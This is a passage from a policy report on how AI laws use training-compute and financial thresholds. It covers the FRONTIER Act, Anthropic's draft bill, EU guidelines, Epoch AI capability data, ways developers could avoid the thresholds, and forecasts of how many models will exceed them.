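The startup has heavy duties only in Europe, where the Act's presumption has no revenue test. The lab is the more worrying case if the point of these laws is to prevent disasters, since a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer has customers. The EU's test and Anthropic's handle that case better than the American bills and statutes.

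*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The revenue threshold works out to about $1.7 billion a year and the spending threshold to about $3.3 billion. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves startups alone.

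The base tier may also cover a startup that downloads and fine-tunes someone else's very large model. The bill's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification of an earlier model. On a literal reading, the startup could count the original run toward its own total and immediately become a frontier developer. It would face only the lighter duties, but no revenue condition would exempt it. The sponsors may still change the text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that they were rewriting the clause on state laws in November so that stronger state laws would survive, and had not released the full new text.

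### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would make dangerous models hard to halt. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the bill from the opposite direction because of its compute threshold.

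The draft sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American figure. On 17 October Sacks wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He criticized the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals. By that estimate, the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws is already only a tenth of what leading models take.

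Startups have less to fear from the draft if it also has a money test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists a test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, but it takes those figures from the June framework and doesn't attribute them to the bill. Other sources suggest that the bill kept them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also says the rules should apply only to companies that meet one of the two money conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who calls the draft a "translation" of the framework into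 legislative language. But Cimino adds that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants, so his statement doesn't settle whether it includes the money test.

If the draft applies to every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP, Sacks is largely right. By Clark's old estimate, a model of that size cost less than $10 million to train, which many startups can raise.

If the draft keeps the money conditions, the objection is much weaker. A company with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would stay outside the rules however much compute it used, and Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation. The remaining objection concerns mid-sized companies. As training gets cheaper, almost every serious developer will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the compute threshold will exclude almost none of them. The rules would then cover a software company with $600 million in AI revenue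 even if its best model were a hundred times smaller than the leaders'. That would be over-inclusive, but such a company is not a startup and can afford lawyers.

Anthropic presumably keeps the line low because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, which is the reason it gives for possibly adding a capability test later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise the draft. The four main criticisms that Cimino's statement responds to concern state laws, the power to halt models, the level of harm that triggers that power, and the lessons of the summer's security incidents, not the compute line.

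## How well do compute thresholds pick out dangerous models?

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it tend to be more dangerous than the models below it. Its errors are false positives (harmless models above the line) and false negatives (dangerous models below it), which correspond to the over-inclusion and under-inclusion of the railway station rule. Nobody can measure danger directly, so researchers mostly compare compute with scores on general tests of ability and assume that more capable models can do more harm.

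### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need from its design and the amount of data. The developer has good reason to estimate carefully, because a large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Heim (2024) points out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that a law can therefore require strong security during training, before there is a finished model to test. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or designs. A developer that cuts compute to escape a law usually ends up with a weaker model.

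Compute also tracks ability, on average. Under scaling laws, a model's errors in predicting new text fall smoothly as developers use more compute, more data and a larger model. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Versions trained with less compute could hardly do arithmetic, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps occur because tests give no marks for nearly correct answers. Either way, regulators can't tell from a compute total exactly when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

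In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, a study for the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, Denain (2025) compared models' benchmark scores with the compute used to train them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the results were much noisier. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. The data also leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

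### Nine models and two lines

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models near the thresholds. In a version that ends in mid-2025, it identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 22 more that it could not rule out. It gives numeric estimates for 25 of the 33, and only xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. The other 23 fall between the European and American thresholds.

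These figures are rough because developers have mostly stopped publishing them. Epoch AI warns that even the most confident estimates in its wider database may be off by a factor of three in either direction. For some models, it has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose compute is known to be 7.9 × 10²⁴, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Comparing such an estimate with the same model's test scores would also be circular, so the table below leaves out models whose compute Epoch inferred this way.

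The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In the edition with data to December 2025, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. The highest-scoring model at the end of July 2025 was OpenAI's o3-pro, at just under 149, and the last column compares each model with that score. The ranges in brackets are Epoch's margins of uncertainty.

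| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US)? | Capability score | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 125.5 (115.9–128.8) | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 129.3 (119.8–131.6) | None |
| o4-mini | Probably under 10²⁵ | Probably not | No | 144.9 (142.2–146.6) | Both lines miss it |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 120.9 (107.9–124.4) | EU line covers a weak model |
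| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | EU line covers a model that was once the best |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) | US line misses it |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 127.7 (114.7–131.0) | EU line covers a weak model |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 138.7 (134.5–140.6) | None |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 147.4 (144.6–150.0) | None |

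The EU's compute threshold covers three models that scored at least 20 points below the best model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took nearly five times as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, and scores about the same. DeepSeek-V2, also Chinese, roughly matches GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training compute.

The clearest miss is o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that Epoch puts below 10²⁵ because of its size. Grok 3 took at least 46 times as much compute, yet o4-mini scores six points higher, and their ranges don't overlap. The American threshold covers none of the weak models, but it also misses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about as capable as Grok 3. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is probably another miss. It scores 139.3, slightly above Grok 3, but it isn't in the table because Epoch gives no figure for its compute. Epoch's list of 33 models includes none from DeepSeek.

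The nine models are not a random sample, so the table can't be used to estimate an error rate. A regulator might also count compute differently from Epoch. The EU's total includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, so if OpenAI trained o4-mini on the outputs of a larger model, its legal total could be higher than its size suggests. General ability is also different from danger. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, had the top overall score in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that month but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. If two leading models can differ like that, a single compute total is weak evidence of whether a model is good at hacking or biology.

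### Ability that training compute doesn't measure

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text and then improve it with further training, called post-training. Most AI laws with a compute threshold were written, or copy laws written, when pretraining used nearly all the compute and larger pretraining runs produced most of the progress. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods, now common in "reasoning models", that made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

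Epoch gives the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. If compute is proportional to cost and the $202 million model takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the $22 million model takes about 2.2 × 10²⁵. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only the $202 million model, although both perform equally well.

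Epoch concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the capabilities index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Each earlier GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had kept to that pattern. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's estimate from benchmark scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its post on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's training cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which suggests a total well above 10²⁶.

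Epoch expected this to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and better models would again need more compute. If that is right, compute will become a better guide again, provided the law counts post-training, as the EU and the FRONTIER Act both do. Outsiders can't easily check this. In 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, while Sacks's figure for leading models, roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, is twice Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

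Training totals also don't count the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if it works on it for longer, so the same model is more capable for a user who pays for more compute. Epoch scored o4-mini on its high reasoning setting and lists no such setting for Grok 3, which may account for part of the gap between their scores. A training-compute threshold classifies a model only once, regardless of how much compute its users later buy.

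Other improvements reduce the compute needed for training. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the corporate lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes several, including "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some parts of a model for each input, and Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a threshold will push developers, for purely legal reasons, towards designs that use less compute. But their complaint is about which number lawmakers picked. They don't want to replace the number with a broad standard, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

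Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, placed the argument within a decades-old dispute among computer scientists over whether bigger is always better. The essay came out in July 2024, two months before OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the question has since become much more pressing.

### Biology models

Compute thresholds work worst for narrow models. Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. A threshold at that level therefore misses every known biology model, including any that could help someone design a pathogen.

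Some American rules set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. In April 2024 Heim counted one model that appeared to exceed the 10²³ threshold for biology in Biden's executive order. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese AI that bans certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. By contrast, California's SB 53 covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use, so a specialised biology model would fall outside it however much compute its training used. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that small specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, or more so.

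A lower compute threshold for biology models misses fewer dangerous ones, but it still uses compute as a proxy for danger. It also requires lawmakers to guess which fields are dangerous before they write the law.

### Using the number as a filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these faults. Heim calls a threshold a trigger for further scrutiny that shouldn't by itself decide which rules apply to a model, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it a filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which regulators would have every model above the threshold tested for dangerous abilities and would restrict only those whose results gave cause for concern.

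Under that system, a false positive leads to an unnecessary round of testing, while a false negative leaves a dangerous model untested. If testing a model costs $2 million and prevents $1 billion of harm when the model is dangerous, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if more than one in 500 of the extra models is dangerous. Testing all 23 models that Epoch puts between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would cost $46 million, which would be worthwhile if there were more than a 4.6 percent chance that one of them would otherwise cause $1 billion of harm.

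The filter argument therefore supports a low compute threshold with light duties, but existing laws don't combine the two. The EU's threshold is low, but models above it are presumed to be subject to heavy duties, so each false positive creates a large burden. California has light duties for developers with modest revenue, but its threshold is ten times higher, so the law doesn't cover models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filter argument is a good reason to use compute somewhere in a law, but it doesn't justify either of these combinations.

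A filter also misses models like o4-mini, which fall below even the low threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold again, but each reduction adds more weak models to test. If o4-mini is as small as Epoch thinks, a threshold low enough to include it would also include Qwen2.5-72B.

### Governance misspecification

Every proxy is wrong sometimes, so a few bad cases don't show that a rule has failed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a more serious fault, governance misspecification, in which careless drafting or an unforeseen change in technology stops a proxy from working as lawmakers intended, making the rule ineffective or harmful. The idea comes from AI safety research, where misspecification means giving a system a goal that only roughly matches what its designers want.

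A ban on sleeping in railway stations can show the difference between a rule that is imprecise and one that people have learned to get around. The ban wrongly covers tired passengers from the start, but it still keeps most people from moving in for the night. If those people learn to sit up until morning playing cards, they will take up the benches just as before. The same ban will then no longer serve its purpose, because it will catch only tired passengers.

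Compute is now a poor way to rank two strong models, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show, because post-training and running time matter so much. It still separates leading models from the mass of small ones fairly well. It is also better at finding companies than models. A regulator that missed o4-mini would still have noticed OpenAI, which appears on Epoch's list several times, but would not have found DeepSeek that way.

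A threshold on training compute could also do harm. If a developer can avoid legal duties by pretraining a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, the threshold rewards a method that makes dangerous abilities cheaper to produce. Nobody has shown that any developer has changed its designs for this reason, and competition and cost give developers strong reasons to use this method anyway.

### Triggers based on the company

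If compute thresholds pick out companies better than they pick out models, a law could instead cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever the size of its models.

GPT-5 is the best evidence for a test based on a developer's spending. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the total compute used to develop it, including experiments, was probably higher. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A training compute threshold would have treated GPT-5 as less worrying than GPT-4.5, while a spending test would have reflected the growth in OpenAI's research and development.

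A spending test also fits duties that concern the whole company. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff can use a dangerous model internally for months before any customer sees it, so rules on security or internal use make more sense if they apply to everything a developer is working on. A company can also tell early whether it meets the test, because it knows last year's spending before it starts training.

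Research spending is a better test than revenue because a lab can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. But officials would need rules for deciding which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as AI research at a company like Google. Counting training operations also involves hard choices, but the machines log the work.

A company test covers every harmless model that a large developer makes, unless a second test excludes them. It misses a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's powerful model or trains a biology model for a few million dollars. Such fine-tuning is likely to become more common. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. A law that covers only big spenders would regulate most new abilities when they first appear but miss many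 of the people who can use them half a year later.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply their heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a financial threshold. Requiring both reduces the number of false positives, but it also exempts every developer that either test would miss. OpenAI would pass both because it has many large models, but a rich company that specialised in models like o4-mini would fall below the compute threshold and escape the heavier duties, however much it earned or spent. If lawmakers want the threshold mainly as a filter, they should have regulators keep looking at any developer that exceeds either a compute threshold or a research-spending threshold. They could limit the cost to smaller companies by keeping the duties at that stage light.

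## How can a threshold be protected against avoidance?

A sharp threshold makes it expensive to go even slightly over. Suppose a law's duties cost $5 million, and a developer planning a training run just above the threshold would lose only $3 million in sales by keeping it just below. The developer will probably trim the run. A developer planning a run a hundred times the threshold would have to cut most of it to avoid the duties, so mainly companies near the threshold are tempted to trim.

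Staying under a threshold can serve the rule's purpose. A driver who slows from 60 to 54 to avoid a ticket is doing what the speed limit is meant to achieve, and a developer that trains a smaller, weaker model may be doing the same. Avoidance is a problem when a company lowers the measured number but not the danger, like Korobkin's reveller, who keeps his stereo at 99 decibels to stay under a noise limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* links this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The paper also notes that training compute is harder to manipulate than other technical measures.

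There appears to be no proven case of an AI developer arranging its work to stay below a compute threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that let developers build more capable models with less training compute. They call the resulting loopholes "potential" and name no company that has used one to avoid a law.

The lack of proven cases is weak evidence, though, because outsiders could hardly detect avoidance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover developers that own their chips.

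### Counting everything that goes into a model

The simplest protection is to count compute broadly. The EU AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. President Biden's executive order didn't specify this, so, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges several models, the compute used to train each one counts too. The Commission also treats any work the developer does on a model after its large pretraining run, including after release, as development of the same model. A developer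 therefore can't restart the count by calling an improved version a new model.

The Commission's count excludes safety evaluations, exploratory research that only adds to the staff's knowledge, and synthetic data that is already public, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. These exclusions keep the count workable, but their boundaries are unclear. Rejected samples count if the rest of the batch is used for training, while a failed data-generation experiment does not count if the developer discards the results. Someone therefore has to decide whether a developer ran one successful experiment with a lot of waste or several failed experiments and a successful one.

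The broad count reduces certainty only slightly. Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, so one could honestly report 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.25 × 10²⁵, but this matters only for models close to the threshold. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "cumulative" means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and by Kaplow's reasoning this gives developers most of the benefit of a rule.

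### Modified models

A broad count covers a developer's work on its own model, but other companies also modify models. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone at the end of 2024. A law that treated everyone who modified a large model as a frontier developer would cover thousands of hobbyists and small firms.

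The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. It takes the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. The measure is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies that modify models will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

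Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower cutoff of 15 percent for the American threshold. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. Under a well-known scaling law, a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varies randomly by about 1 percent, so they set the target at a 2 percent improvement. That requires multiplying compute by 0.98 to the power −1/0.15, or about 1.144, an increase of 14.4 percent that they rounded up to 15. Fine-tuning above that share would count toward the threshold, even if a developer spreads it over several rounds.

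The final version of California's SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead. It covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

The table shows how these tests, and a literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, would apply to three hypothetical companies that modify someone else's model. In these examples, each company knows how much compute the original took, and the two larger modifications cost more than $10 million.

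| Would the test cover the company that modifies the model? | Adds 10²² FLOP to a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ | Adds 4 × 10²⁵ to the same model | Adds 2 × 10²⁵ to a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: more than a third of the original | No | No | No |
| SB 1047, final version: at least 3 × 10²⁵ on a covered model | No | Yes | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: more than 15 percent counts toward 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes |
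| FRONTIER Act, read literally: all compute counts toward 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act's wording is the hardest to avoid, but it covers even a company that adds almost nothing. The EU test can miss a company that adds a lot. In the middle column, a company uses four times the compute that would create a presumption of systemic risk for a model trained from scratch, yet it still falls under the one-third line. The line is only indicative, so the Commission could disregard it. The Commission also concedes that few modifications may meet the test today.

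Under the EU test, two companies could also make the same change and have different duties because one knew more about the original model's compute. The usual line is a third of that compute. If a company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the general threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is a twentieth of the usual line. This could come up often, since developers have mostly stopped publishing their compute, but the fallback does give the less informed company a number to work with.

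None of the share-based tests would catch a small group that teaches an open model a dangerous narrow skill. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge research in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute greatly improved performance on particular tasks. A threshold that low would again cover hobbyists.

### Distillation and other ways to save compute

Distillation is harder to deal with because a small model can gain abilities from a large one with far less compute. The Commission doesn't count the operations used to train the large model, so a small model trained on its outputs can stay below the 10²⁵ threshold.

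Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a law either cover every model distilled from a parent above the threshold, even if the developer never released the parent, or lower the threshold for distilled models to account for the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that saving at up to a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would put the American threshold for these models at 10²⁵ and the European one at 10²⁴.

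The parent test is the better of the two. It would cover a model like o4-mini if OpenAI trained it on the outputs of a covered model, and OpenAI would know whether it had. The test works less well across companies. A developer that trains on another company's outputs may not know how much compute the parent's training used, and one that trains on text from the web will include some chatbot output unintentionally. Lawmakers could limit the test to parents that the developer or its affiliates own. Companies would then know whether the test covered them, but the law would not cover developers that distil a rival's model.

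The tenfold discount is much less certain than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a wide range of savings, and in the experiment they chart, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At that rate, a distilled model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the lower American line would cover only the distilled model.

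They propose a similar discount for developers that enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parts. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20 to 76 percent, so they suggest an American threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, or 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious. They admit that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure such savings. A law with a separate discount for each technique would look like Diver's tables for retiring pilots, and someone would have to revise it whenever engineers found a new way to save compute.

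Pistillo and Villalobos's last proposal is to count inference, the compute that a finished model uses to answer a request. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request is worth about 100 times more training compute. They would add that equivalent to the training total, so a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train could count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Of their proposals, this one would reduce legal certainty the most. The exchange rate differs by task, as they accept, and their "normal" amount comes from a theoretical ideal that most models don't follow. The total could also depend on how much compute customers buy after release. A developer could no longer know before training whether the law would cover its model, and knowing that in advance was the main reason to use compute as the measure.

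### Companies under common control

A company could also divide the work, or the revenue, among legally separate firms. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together with the developer's. The nearest European equivalent for compute is the Commission's rule that work done on a developer's behalf counts as the developer's own.

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a sister company then improves it with another 2.5 × 10²⁴. If the two are treated as unrelated, the sister company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider, and the first company stays below 10²⁵. If the sister company is acting on the first company's behalf, both amounts count toward one model, and the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. The one-third test therefore needs an affiliates rule to prevent this kind of avoidance.

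Treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as one company creates little uncertainty, because corporate groups know whom they control. Partnerships are harder to classify, because a cloud company may own a large minority stake in an AI lab and supply all its chips without controlling it. The Commission decides case by case whether a modifier is independent, and says that control over the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, may be an important factor. When a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself may be.

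### A standard behind the rule

Each of these clauses deals with a form of avoidance that someone has already thought of, and tax lawyers have long experience of people finding new ones. David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a legislature should back its rules with a broad anti-abuse standard.

His argument starts from Kaplow's point that rules are worth writing for common cases and not for rare ones. A rule that gives the wrong answer in a rare case would normally do little harm. But taxpayers seek out the cases where the error favours them, so those cases become common. If a rule treated a lease of 30 years or more as a sale, for example, companies would start signing 29-year leases with a promise to renew. The legislature could add rules about renewals, options to renew and leases through subsidiaries, but each would have gaps of its own. Or it could let courts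 treat a lease as a sale if it is one in substance. The rule could then stay short, and few people would bother to plan around it because a court could treat a shorter lease as a sale anyway.

In the inequality from earlier in this report, e, the added cost of error, rises as planners find gaps. An anti-abuse standard keeps e down but gives up some of s, the saving from having a fixed answer. Normally only the government can use such a standard to argue that a transaction wasn't what the taxpayer called it, whereas Braithwaite's principles would override the rules whenever the two conflict.

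Tax law's experience with anti-abuse rules has been mixed. When the US Treasury adopted a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships in the mid-1990s, critics called it vague and overbroad. In 2010 Congress codified a court-made doctrine that requires a transaction to have a real economic effect and a substantial purpose apart from saving tax. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, argues that the courts' traditional anti-abuse tests depend on the facts of a case and not on the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which he says leads to "inconsistency and confusion". He would treat the doctrines as presumptions about a statute's meaning that its text or purpose can rebut. His criticism weakens Weisbach's case but doesn't defeat it, because an anti-abuse clause can discourage tax planning even if courts apply it unevenly.

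A purpose test would work for only some kinds of AI avoidance. If a company splits one training run between two subsidiaries for no business reason, a court can ignore the split. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms, similarly forbids companies to split up their services to get under its numerical thresholds. But distilling a small model, or pretraining less and post-training more, saves money, so a company that does either will always have a business reason for it.

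Lawmakers could reach those companies with a clause covering any model as capable as one above the threshold. California's legislators removed a similar test from SB 1047. Under such a clause, every developer below the threshold, including those not trying to avoid it, would have to compare its model with the leading ones, using tests that have weaknesses of their own.

The earlier scope example, in which a threshold cost $10 million to write and saved $48 million over three years, gives a rough idea of the difference. If a purpose clause left one decision in 20 as uncertain as it would be under a standard, the saving would fall to $45 million. If a results clause or a set of discounts left half of the decisions that uncertain, the saving would fall to $18 million. The rule would still pay for itself, but it would lose most of its gain, and the clause or discounts would have to prevent a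 lot of harm to be worth it.

So a purpose clause aimed at artificial arrangements looks worth having, alongside a broad count, an affiliates rule and a parent test for a company's own models. To reduce the remaining uncertainty, a regulator could rule in advance on planned arrangements, as tax authorities already do. This is practical when only a few dozen companies are near the line. If developers engineer models to stay under the threshold, it is probably better to let the regulator designate those models individually than to broaden the threshold to cover them. Under the EU Act, a developer's extra duties after such a designation start only when the Commission informs it, so a company that read the threshold correctly isn't punished for relying on it.

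## How can a fixed number be kept up to date?

Compute thresholds go out of date even when nobody tries to avoid them. Developers spend more on training every year, so ordinary models start to cross the threshold. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so models as capable as those that worried lawmakers fall below it. No single number can correct for both trends, because the first requires a higher threshold and the second a lower one.

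### Ordinary models above the line

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be one-fifth the size of the largest run a year later and 1/125 the size of the largest run three years later.

Developers still have the money to keep increasing training compute. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of that pays for experiments and for serving customers, so training runs may grow more slowly than budgets. The largest run Epoch knew of in 2026 was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual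 growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, so either growth has slowed or developers are keeping their largest runs secret.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass various thresholds by 2028. They assumed that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They also forecast how many models would pass a threshold that rises over time because it is set at a tenth of the largest training run so far.

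The paper's totals for the fixed thresholds include every model released up to a given year, while those for the moving threshold include only that year's new models. In the table below, the number of new models above each fixed threshold is approximate because it is the difference between one year's median total and the next. Brackets show 90 percent intervals.

| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
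|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year above 10²⁵ | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models that year above 10²⁶ | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New models that year above a tenth of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast has held up so far, though the evidence is limited. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵, almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. There appears to be no public count to compare with their figure of 77 for the end of 2026. The ranges their method gave for 2020 to 2023 contained the true counts, but this is a weak test because they built the method on data from those years.

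Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser-known ones. They also don't estimate how many models a law will cover, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe, and some companies that modify models will have duties of their own.

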